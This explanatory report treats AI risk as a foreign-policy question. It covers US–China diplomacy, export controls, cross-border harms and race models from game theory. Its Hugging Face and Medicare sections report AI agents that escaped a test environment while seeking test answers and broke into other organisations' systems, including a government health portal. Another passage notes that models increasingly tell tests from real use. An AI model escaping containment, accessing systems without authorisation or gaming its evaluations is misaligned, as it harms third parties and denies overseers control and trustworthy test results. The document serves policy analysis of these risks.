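# AI risk as a foreign-policy issue when countries compete through their AI firms

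## What would it mean to treat AI risk as foreign policy?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can cause harm far from the country where a company built it, so governments discuss its risks with one another as well as making rules at home. At the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026, President Donald Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). The same day he discussed AI with China's president, Xi Jinping, and said that they both want regulations, according to a Fox News report cited by Bloomberg in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

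The two statements are compatible, since a president can object to rules written by an international body and still want an understanding with one powerful rival. But together they leave it unclear whether foreign policy is supposed to make AI less dangerous or help the United States win the competition over it. People who argue about whether AI risk belongs in foreign policy often have different goals in mind.

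Since September 2026, the Trump administration has called AI "super intelligence", or SI. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Trump prefers the term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. In American documents, SI therefore covers today's chips and chatbots as well as any future machine that outperforms people.

### A shared problem and a contest

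In one sense, AI risk is a foreign-policy issue because several countries share the problem and none can manage it alone. The reasoning rests on the idea of an externality, a harm or benefit to people who had no part in the decision that caused it. A factory that dumps its waste in a river saves money but harms the town downstream. If a border runs between them, the town's government cannot order the factory to stop and has to raise the matter with the government upstream. A company is like the factory if its AI model helps criminals break into hospital computers abroad.

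Xi's public statements mostly take this line. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that he called in Shenzhen for closer coordination against AI's safety risks. According to China's account of the two presidents' talks in September, summarised in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi also proposed that the two sides jointly prevent misuse of AI.

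In the other sense, AI is a contest between states. The main danger is that a rival will get the most capable systems first and gain military and economic power from them, and the task of foreign policy is to prevent that. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took this view in June 2026, when he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to Seth (2026), in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. Bessent was using "risk" to mean what one country might do to the other, whereas Xi was talking about what AI might do to both.

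Whether AI is a shared danger or a contest affects practical decisions. Suppose an American laboratory finds a good way to test whether a model would help a terrorist. If the danger is shared, the United States gains when Chinese laboratories use the same test, so it should give them the method. If AI is a contest, American officials will first want to know what China could learn from the method about American models.

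Governments can hold both views, as Bessent has. In a speech on 10 November, he said that the two countries would keep competing but that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Ten days later he described an understanding with China about keeping humans involved in military decisions, and said it had "nothing to do with competition". Yet he also said, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. That argument combines the two views by giving a safety reason for staying ahead.

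Bessent's Treasury Department has also worked on both dialogue with China and restrictions on it. He is the lead American official on relations with China and has met a Chinese vice premier to set up the dialogue on AI. His department also worked with the National Security Council to write a new rule limiting Chinese companies' use of American AI chips, according to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump gave his speech and met Xi.

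China combines the two views. *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Xi, at the White House in September, called on both countries to manage their rivalry and keep AI under human control. A year earlier he had proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and said that AI should be a "public good for the international community". The Institute for China-America Studies (ICAS, 2025) saw the proposal as a way to position China as an alternative to the United States in setting AI and trade rules. Both descriptions may be right, since the country that founds an organisation usually has some influence over its rules, and those rules might still reduce harm. But a rival has reason to be suspicious even when the offer is sincere.

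A government that holds both views will probably find some agreements much easier than others. A hotline for warning each other of accidents would not reduce either side's lead, but a cap on model capabilities would, because the follower could catch up while the leader was held at the cap. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, similarly said of the Shenzhen meeting in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that the two sides might want to begin with something easy.

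### The instruments

Six kinds of instrument come up repeatedly in the debate.

- A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, have given up a class of weapon and admit inspectors to chemical plants.
- A bilateral channel is a standing line of contact between two governments, such as the incident channel on which Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026, by which each side is to alert the other to serious AI incidents.
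- A common standard is a technical rule that several countries adopt. One could imagine a single test of whether a model helps a novice to make a pathogen, which laboratories in every participating country would run before release.
- A market-access condition allows only firms or countries that meet a standard to sell in a market, much as a country may turn away cars that fail its crash tests.
- An export control is a legal limit on selling a technology abroad or giving foreigners access to it. The American chip rule of November 2026 is one.
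- A summit declaration records what leaders say they intend, usually without legal force. The United States and nine partners, among them India, Japan and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration in San Francisco on 15 November about protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*.

Much of the appeal of export controls and market-access conditions is that a government can impose them without anyone else's consent. They can also apply far beyond its borders. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, under the chip rule, a seller anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Earlier controls dealt mainly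 with physical shipments, so a company that couldn't buy a chip might still have been able to rent time on one in a third country.

A government cannot obtain a rival's promise to restrain the rival's firms without an agreement, and each party to an agreement needs a way to verify that the other is keeping it. The chip rule includes a form of verification, although the United States imposed it rather than negotiating it. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes how exporters must obtain and keep records of the checks that a foreign data centre makes on its customers, including who owns those customers. If the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information, the exporter must resolve the doubt before going ahead. This works because the data centre wants American chips. The rule gives Washington no comparable information about a laboratory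 in China that runs on Chinese chips.

Other measures involve no foreign government. A legislature can pass a law requiring companies to test their models or report accidents, and it doesn't have to wait for other countries. Liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, gives a company a reason to be careful without an official having to specify how. It works best when victims can identify the company and sue it, and both are harder across a border. It also stops deterring when the damage would exceed everything the company owns. Voluntary commitments, such as a developer's published promise to test each model before release, are quick to make and can draw on knowledge that officials lack. But the developer can withdraw them, and they don't bind its competitors.

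Open weights are particularly hard to control through domestic measures. A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and a developer that publishes them allows anyone to run or alter the model. Once people have copies, the developer can no longer withdraw the model. A country can forbid its own companies to publish weights, but its residents can still download a model that a foreign company has published. Export controls do not necessarily fill this gap. The Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 that would have controlled certain model weights. According to Morrison Foerster, Trump's Commerce Department never enforced it, and the chip rule of November 2026 tightened the limits on hardware but formally removed the category for weights.

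Foreign and domestic policy overlap more than the two groups of instruments suggest. A market-access condition is a domestic law that affects foreigners, and a state that has signed a treaty usually needs domestic law to carry it out. For instance, the American bureau responsible for export controls also has Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations, which turn treaty commitments into legal duties for American companies.

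### Governments, firms and everyone else

The most capable general-purpose models come from a small number of companies, known as frontier developers, and most of these are in the United States or China. Any agreement to limit such models therefore depends heavily on those two governments. Other countries may make chips, supply materials or host data centres, which gives them something to bargain with. Many more only use the models, and the same externality applies to them, since a bad decision in California or Hangzhou can harm them even though they had no say in it.

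Even a well-connected country can face export restrictions. Singapore was among the signatories in San Francisco on 15 November. Four days later the chip rule added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that buyers there might divert them. The rule exempts qualifying users with headquarters in the United States, provided that the exporter reports the transaction. An American company building a data centre in Malaysia may therefore avoid a requirement that a Malaysian company has to meet. This gives American firms an advantage, whatever the rule does for security, and the governments of those five countries will almost certainly notice.

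Private ownership complicates matters for the two leading powers too. When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear warheads, each owned its warheads and could order its officers to dismantle them. A government that negotiates over AI is making promises about what companies will do, so it needs legal power over them, or at least their cooperation, before its promises are credible. It also depends on them for information, because a developer usually knows sooner and better than any ministry what its newest model can do. The two governments may not have equal control over their companies. Beijing has many informal ways to direct a private company, whereas an American president who promised to slow down a laboratory might need Congress to pass a law, which the laboratory could challenge in court.

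Companies also take part in making the policy. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, attended the Trump–Xi summits in Beijing in May and Washington in September. The chip rule is open to public comment until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advise data-centre operators and chip designers to consider raising their concerns, directly or through trade associations.

Governments also want these companies to succeed on their own territory. Regulatory competition means setting rules partly to attract or keep firms. For example, two towns on either side of a border might both want their shops to close on Sundays. If only one closes them, its shoppers cross to the other, so both towns allow Sunday opening and end up with a rule neither wanted. This is a race to the bottom, in which regulatory competition leaves every place with weaker rules than it would choose if the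 others matched it. Firms can also engage in regulatory arbitrage by moving their activity to wherever the rules are laxest, as a shipowner may register a vessel in a country that seldom inspects ships.

Regulatory competition isn't always a race to the bottom. Two towns might really disagree about whether shops should open on Sundays, in which case a common rule would make someone worse off. Competition can also raise standards, if shoppers prefer the town with the better-kept market.

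## Which AI risks cross borders?

A common rule for countries is easier to justify when one country's choices harm people in another than when the two want different things. AI can cause harm abroad in several ways, and the affected country can protect itself against some much better than others.

### How the harm travels

AI risks most often cross borders through ordinary trade. A company trains a model in one country and sells access to it in others over the internet, so a flaw in the model affects customers in all of them. At least 700 million people use the leading AI systems each week, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. People who aren't customers can also be harmed. For example, a fraudster in one country can use a model from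 a second to write scam messages to pensioners in a third.

This route has a wide reach but is the easiest to police, because the company controls the computers that run the model. It can look for misuse, close accounts and correct a fault for everyone at once. A company that has published a model's weights can't do any of this for the copies that other people run.

The benefits of open weights cross borders too. A university in Nairobi can adapt an open-weight model to a local language without paying the developer or sending it any data. In a foreword to the Safety Report, India's minister for information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, listed "responsible openness" of models among the essentials for India and the Global South. Countries that had no part in building the models would lose these benefits under a rule against publishing weights, and they may well resist it.

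Autonomous agents can do harm in countries where nobody has bought or downloaded them. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching websites and running code, with little supervision. If its developer gives it internet access, it can reach a poorly defended computer in another country as easily as one nearby. The developer may only be running a private test and not intend to affect anyone else.

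A model can also help someone make a biological or chemical weapon by supplying expertise they lack. The user may be in a different country from the model's developer, and a contagious disease could spread from there to many others, whereas a chemical attack would mostly harm people near the place of release. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. These tests do not show that anyone has built a weapon this way.

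Estimates of the possible damage are weaker still. EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) describes a study in which 64 experts considered how well Australian law would handle five AI threats. They thought misuse of dangerous capabilities, which covers both cyberattacks and biological weapons, could kill 200 to 1,000 Australians a year or cause $2 billion to $20 billion of damage, and 42% expected worse. These are guesses about something that hasn't happened, and the people who announced them were arguing for regulation.

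Loss of control means that a highly capable system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. A border would offer no protection if the system could run on computers in other countries or do damage through them. Researchers disagree about how likely this is. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's website, includes it among four dangers that worry rival governments, along with cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and mass manipulation, but calls it the most debated. People in other countries have to rely on the developer's tests, which have become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a developer could unknowingly release a dangerous system.

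Software that unfairly marks down women when ranking job applicants is mainly a domestic risk. The company that wrote it may be foreign, but the employer who uses it, the woman who doesn't get the job and the court that can hear her complaint are usually in the same country. Her government can forbid employers to use the software, whatever the law is where its maker is based, and applicants in her country are not much worse off if another country tolerates it. An Australian Senate committee took this approach to AI at work in 2024, according to TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*. The committee observed that large multinationals had pioneered many of the systems, but it wanted Australian law to treat uses that affect workers' rights as high-risk and to extend existing rules on health and safety at work.

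### The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches

The best evidence of AI causing trouble across borders concerns agents, and much of it comes from OpenAI's disclosures. In July 2026 the company was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models escaped from their closed test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share AI models and code. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were looking for answers to the test and were not trying to cause damage. They also got into accounts on four other services, which OpenAI did not name, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says rogue AI agent attack hit other companies* (2026).

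Hugging Face is headquartered in New York, so this was mainly one American company's models breaking into another American company, and American police and courts had authority over both. Developers abroad who keep their work on the site had to trust the two companies to contain the damage. Their governments could read OpenAI's public statement of 21 July (OpenAI, 2026), but they had no obvious power over how either company handled the incident.

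After the breach, OpenAI began searching records of its models' online activity. Business Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) reports that by 2 October the company had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity. Some of the websites involved belonged to governments and universities. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* quotes OpenAI's explanation that models doing research often go to authoritative sources of public information. If so, governments should expect agents to turn up on their websites even when nobody has sent them to attack.

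One of the organisations was Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from documents that the government released in November. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending broke into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed Services Australia's address for tip-offs from the public.

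Staff noticed OpenAI's email a day and a half later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the incident until 19 September. OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, but nine days of it passed inside the Australian government, where officials had rated the incident "low" in impact. Australian systems had also failed to detect the breach in June. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

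The OpenAI agent's breach of Australia's Medicare web portal did little harm. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". Researchers lost the use of a statistics service, and the government had to pay for an investigation. The breach drew attention mostly because it was new. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) suggests it could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

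Australia had few powers to use against the company. In December 2025, it had dropped a plan for mandatory rules on high-risk AI, according to Mondaq's *Australia Now Has A National AI Plan. Now What?*. Its replacement provided for the AI Safety Institute, but as an adviser without statutory powers, as IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* explains. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that companies could decide whether to report such a breach, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

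Unauthorised access to restricted data is a crime in Australia, but the offence assumes a human culprit. An AI agent has no legal personality and so cannot have intent or knowledge in law, says Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*. A prosecutor would have to prove the company's intent or knowledge, and the company may not have foreseen what its agent would do. In November the federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun a criminal investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

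Nearly all of these gaps would have existed without a border. If an Australian company's agent had broken into the portal, the company would have been just as free to keep quiet, and a prosecutor would have had the same trouble proving intent. The border mattered because OpenAI's security team and records were in the United States, so Australian investigators depended on the company's cooperation. OpenAI cooperated, but a less willing company, or one in a hostile country, might have refused.

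### Four reasons to coordinate

Bengio and colleagues assess risks and make no policy recommendations. One of their lead writers, Stephen Clare, had earlier co-written *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The paper starts from the premise that international cooperation is complex and costly and that not every AI issue needs it. Dennis, Clare and colleagues checked each of nine policy areas, covering data, computing power and models, for four factors that give states a reason to cooperate: cross-border externalities, regulatory arbitrage, uneven governance capacity and interoperability.

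The Medicare case is an example of an externality. OpenAI decides how closely to monitor its agents and pays for the monitoring, but Services Australia bears part of the harm when it fails. The US government may also care less about that harm than about similar harm at home.

Regulatory arbitrage is a particular problem with computing power, because a company that dislikes one country's checks on data-centre customers can rent in another. Dennis and colleagues found strong benefits from international governance of the companies that sell computing power.

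Uneven capacity means some governments lack the money or staff to manage a risk themselves. Kwon's company was spending more than US$500,000 (about A$717,000) a day searching its records for incidents. Australia gave its AI Safety Institute A$30 million, which would have paid for about six weeks of that search. Australia is a rich country, and most governments would have less to spend. If several of them shared the work of testing models, each would need fewer specialists.

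Interoperability means that different countries' rules work together. California requires companies to report "critical safety incidents", and New York's law requires notification within about 72 hours, according to GCSP. A company that had to inform 100 organisations in many countries could face a different definition and deadline in each country. A common form would reduce its paperwork and help officials see whether two countries were describing the same fault.

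These reasons to cooperate call for different amounts of diplomacy. Technical experts could agree on a reporting form, and a rich country can lend staff to a poor one without asking anyone else. Arbitrage is harder to deal with because a government has to persuade another to adopt a rule that may drive business away. Even when countries have a reason to cooperate, the drawbacks of an agreement may outweigh its benefits.

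### Weakest links and best shots

The number of countries that have to take part also matters. *Why Cooperate?* (2007), by the economist Scott Barrett, examines this question for global public goods, which benefit people everywhere whether or not they helped to provide them. For some of these goods, the best single effort is enough. If one country deflects an asteroid, it saves all the others. Cutting greenhouse gases depends on the sum of efforts, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest link, since the disease could spread again from the last country that had it.

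Barrett was not writing about AI, but his types fit its risks fairly well.

| Risk | Type of public good | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud with models sold abroad | Sum of efforts | Every company that polices its customers prevents some of the harm |
| Agents breaking into foreign computers | Sum of efforts | Every developer that contains its agents prevents some break-ins |
| Dangerous open weights | Weakest link | People everywhere can download a model that one company publishes |
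| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Weakest link | An attacker needs only one capable model that will help |
| Loss of control | Weakest link for prevention, best shot for research | One uncontrolled system might be enough to cause a disaster, but any developer could use a good method of control |
| Biased hiring software | Not a global public good | A country's rules protect its own applicants |

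An example with invented numbers shows how much the type of risk matters. Suppose ten countries each have one company with an equally capable model, and people around the world make 1,000 attempts in a year to get help with a biological weapon. A strict country's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts, while a lax country's stop only 20. If all ten countries are strict, 10 attempts succeed, compared with 800 if all ten are lax.

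If nine countries are strict, one is lax, and the attempts are spread evenly, each model receives 100 attempts. One succeeds in each strict country and 80 succeed in the lax one, for a total of 89. The nine strict countries have prevented most of the harm, even though the tenth has hardly tried, because the result depends on the sum of all ten countries' efforts. This is a fair model of agents that get into foreign websites by accident, since nobody is deliberately choosing the most careless developer's agent.

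People who want a weapon do look for the laxest model. If all of them find and use it, all 1,000 attempts go to the tenth country and 800 succeed, the same number as if no country had safeguards. The nine strict countries then get no benefit from the safeguards they paid for. Stopping 100% of attempts on their own models instead of 99% would not change the total, but the tenth country could cut it from 800 to 10 by matching their safeguards.

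This result assumes that the ten models are equally good. If the lax country's model is so far behind the others that its help is useful only one time in ten, the 800 successes fall to 80. A country without a capable model of its own can't be the weakest link in this sense, unless it lets foreign companies develop or run one there. An agreement on weapons or open weights might therefore need only the few countries with frontier developers, which would make it much easier to negotiate than one among nearly 200. But if it gets cheaper to build a model of a given ability, the number of such countries will grow, and the agreement would have to admit new members over time.

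The best-shot part of the table is more encouraging. A laboratory that discovers how to keep a highly capable system under control can publish the method, making it free for other countries to use. But some developers may not adopt it if it makes their models slower or more expensive, and preventing loss of control would then depend on the weakest link again.

### When a country can protect itself

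Billions of spam messages cross borders, and countries deal with them mostly through filters, with little help from treaties. A government worried about foreign AI can likewise take some measures at home before it asks other governments for help.

A country can strengthen its own defences. The Medicare portal was an old system, and after the breach the responsible minister asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected one. Kwon called the intrusion "not super-sophisticated". Australia's Department of Home Affairs had already advised agencies to fix long-neglected security basics and told them they did not need the most advanced AI models to stay protected, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, tells boards to accept brief outages so that staff can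 fix weaknesses sooner. These measures work against criminals and foreign spies as well as stray AI agents, and they would probably have been enough to prevent the Medicare breach.

Hardening systems may not be enough against the most capable models. OpenAI and Hugging Face employ plenty of people who understand computer security, yet the agents got into both companies' systems. Hardening also makes the potential victims pay. Greg Sadler, who led the Australian study with 64 experts, objects that local businesses cannot manage the risks that developers build into their models. He compares making those businesses responsible with telling drivers to install their own airbags. On that view, a country has to harden its systems but should also try to make developers more careful.

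A country can address some AI risks on its own by regulating what companies sell at home. Australia plans to impose safeguards on AI companies "when operating in Australia", according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). A new regulator would be able to penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or are slow to report incidents, and the government intends to bring the law before parliament in 2027. Such rules should be enough for harm that comes from the product itself, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, if companies want to keep selling in that country.

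OpenAI was using the agent that entered the Medicare portal internally, not selling it, and the agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Australia can still threaten OpenAI's Australian business over what the company does in California. If OpenAI had been required to notify Australia within 72 hours of discovering the breach, it would have done so by about 15 August instead of 10 September. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they would welcome such a duty. It would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach, and Australia would have no leverage over a laboratory that doesn't want Australian customers.

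Liability has a similar limit. Information Age reports that an official review has suggested Australia consider a new offence of "failure to prevent". This would avoid the difficulty Hattie describes, because a court would decide whether the company had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm, without having to establish what anyone intended. The offence could work well against OpenAI, which has a team in Australia and sent Kwon from the United States to answer questions. But to punish a company with no money or staff in the country, Australia would have to ask a foreign government for help from its courts or police.

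Domestic measures can deal with biased hiring software and most faults in products sold openly. They can also keep break-ins by AI agents to a tolerable level, as long as defences improve about as fast as the agents do. Countries with little money or expertise will find it hard to limit these break-ins, which is a reason to help them even without a treaty.

Domestic measures do much less against a biological weapon. A government can and should stockpile vaccines and require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers, but an epidemic may begin in a country that has done neither. It also cannot recall a foreign model that its residents have already downloaded, or switch off a system that has escaped from a foreign laboratory. To be safe from these risks, a country needs the countries with the most capable models to be careful too. Australia joined more than 20 other countries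 in backing a call for control of frontier models two days after its prime minister's office learned of the Medicare breach, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*. The leaders of Finland and Norway, which have no frontier developers of their own, had started the initiative.

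## Why might competition make governments regulate too little?

The governments that can order frontier developers to be careful, chiefly those of the United States and China, are also competing with each other. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices in which each side's best move depends on what the other does, helps explain how they might behave.

### Two countries, two kinds of rule

Suppose countries A and B each choose strict or lax safety rules for AI without knowing the other's choice. The tables show how much each country values each outcome, with A's number first. In the prisoner's dilemma, a country does best when it alone is lax, because its firms can then overtake competitors that have to follow strict rules.

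| Prisoner's dilemma | B strict | B lax |
|---|---|---|
| A strict | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A lax | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A gains a point by being lax, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B is strict, and 2 instead of 1 if B is lax. B faces the same choice, so both countries end up lax with 2 points each, although both would rather have 3. This is a race to the bottom, and two governments can fall into it even if both understand it. Promising to be strict doesn't help, since each would gain by breaking the promise. They need an enforced penalty of more than one point for being lax. If the penalty is 1.5 points, for example, a lax country gets only 2.5 against a strict partner, less than the 3 it would get by being strict.

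In the assurance game, a country would rather have strict rules on both sides than be the only one with lax rules. It might prefer this if a careless winner would probably suffer from the disaster too.

| Assurance game | B strict | B lax |
|---|---|---|
| A strict | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A lax | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

With these payoffs, A should now be strict if it thinks B will probably be strict, and lax if it thinks B will probably be lax. Inspections or published test results might give each side enough confidence that the other will be strict, so neither has to make threats. That confidence wouldn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because A gains from being lax even when it is certain that B will be strict.

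Writers on AI disagree about which game describes the competition between states. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats it as a prisoner's dilemma, on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk and badly controlled AI is a future one. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to build superintelligent AI is a "trust dilemma", which is much the same as an assurance game. They think the race would make both a great-power war and a loss of control more likely, so a state that puts its survival first should prefer to cooperate.

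Whether a government is in a prisoner's dilemma depends on the payoffs its officials believe in, so this could differ between governments or change after an election. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that some officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. A government run by such officials would be in a prisoner's dilemma, even if its rival was not.

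### Racing to the precipice

The tables are based on the assumption that strict rules are a handicap, but they don't show how large it is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which teams, which could be companies or countries, compete to be the first to build a very powerful AI. Each team decides for itself how much safety to give up.

Every team has a capability, which is how good it is at building AI. It then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

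A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 minus its "enmity" toward that team. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities. Call the leader's safety level s, its lead in capability over the second team d, and the enmity e. To overtake, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − d. It would then win, with an expected payoff of about s − d. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as

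s − d ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ d ÷ e.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing the race, so it chooses the smaller of 1 and d ÷ e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the enmity is 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. The leader can't do any better than this. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win with a level just under 0.3, and would do so because its expected payoff would be just under 0.3, compared with 0.25 if it let the leader win.

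People who want to secure a national lead first and people who want diplomacy can both find support in this formula, because a bigger lead and lower enmity each allow more safety. But a policy may change both the lead and enmity. If export controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety level would still be 0.4. The formula also assumes that the leader uses its whole lead for safety, which a government that wants to stay ahead might not do.

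More teams usually mean more danger. When no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 50% chance of disaster with two teams and 80% with five, assuming enmity is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 1. With more rivals, a team is less likely to win, and it bears the extra risk from its own carelessness only if it wins. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Extra teams then make the winner more likely to be strong enough not to need to cut corners.

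Information can also make the race more dangerous. In a model with two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities from 0 to 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows either capability. It is 33% if each team knows its own, and about 42% if each also knows the other's. A team that knows its rival is close behind also knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race. If this is right, spying on a rival's laboratories might make a government less careful.

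### When safety research backfires

Better safety knowledge may not reduce the danger in a race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, uses a model of states competing over a risky technology to show why. The reason is risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when each one seems less dangerous, just as a driver with better brakes may drive faster.

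A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a country expects its rival to build a safe system eventually, and its enmity is 0.2, so waiting is worth 0.8. It could deploy a rushed system now and win, unless there is a disaster. It will deploy only if the chance of disaster is below 20%. At 30% it waits, and the rushed system harms nobody. If researchers then reduce the risk to 15%, the country deploys the system, and everyone faces a 15% chance of disaster that they didn't face before.

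With an enmity of 0.5, the country would have deployed the system even at 30%, and the same research would have halved the danger. This fits the condition that Stafford, Trager and Dafoe put on their result, which is that risk compensation weakens or reverses the benefit of safety research when competitors are *not* yet deploying the riskiest technology. Bitter rivals who would take the risk anyway are therefore good candidates for sharing safety methods, although they may be the least willing to share them.

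The two models also differ on close races. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, a smaller lead always means less safety. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a country that is behind but fairly capable, and very hostile to the leader, will cut corners on safety because it has little chance otherwise. If it catches up, it no longer needs to gamble, and the shared risk falls. But a weak or only moderately hostile country avoids the risky technology unless it catches up. Keeping a capable and hostile rival slightly behind could therefore be more dangerous than either a tie or a commanding lead.

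### Newer models

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) connects the two payoff tables. In its model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligent AI or to pause, and a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of the AI. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues' model, it allows the harm from a disaster to exceed the benefit of winning.

One case in the model is a winner-takes-all race between two equally capable states, with little doubt about what it takes to build the technology. The model's formulas give a prisoner's dilemma if losing control would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, the states are in an assurance game. Above that, each pauses whatever the other does. When one state is well ahead, the leader may also pause while the laggard keeps racing because it sees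 a chance to overtake.

Roussel and colleagues think that governments may be moving towards the higher figures. They cite open letters, opinion polls and summits since 2023, and the safety institutes that several governments have founded. This evidence shows that more people are worried, but founding an institute is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

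*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. The firms race if the risk is low and pace themselves if it is high, slowing down so that safety can catch up. In between, both racing and pacing are stable, as in the assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Their model counts only lost profits, and they observe that firms that cared about wider losses would find it easier to hold back. Governments should have more reason than firms to care about those losses.

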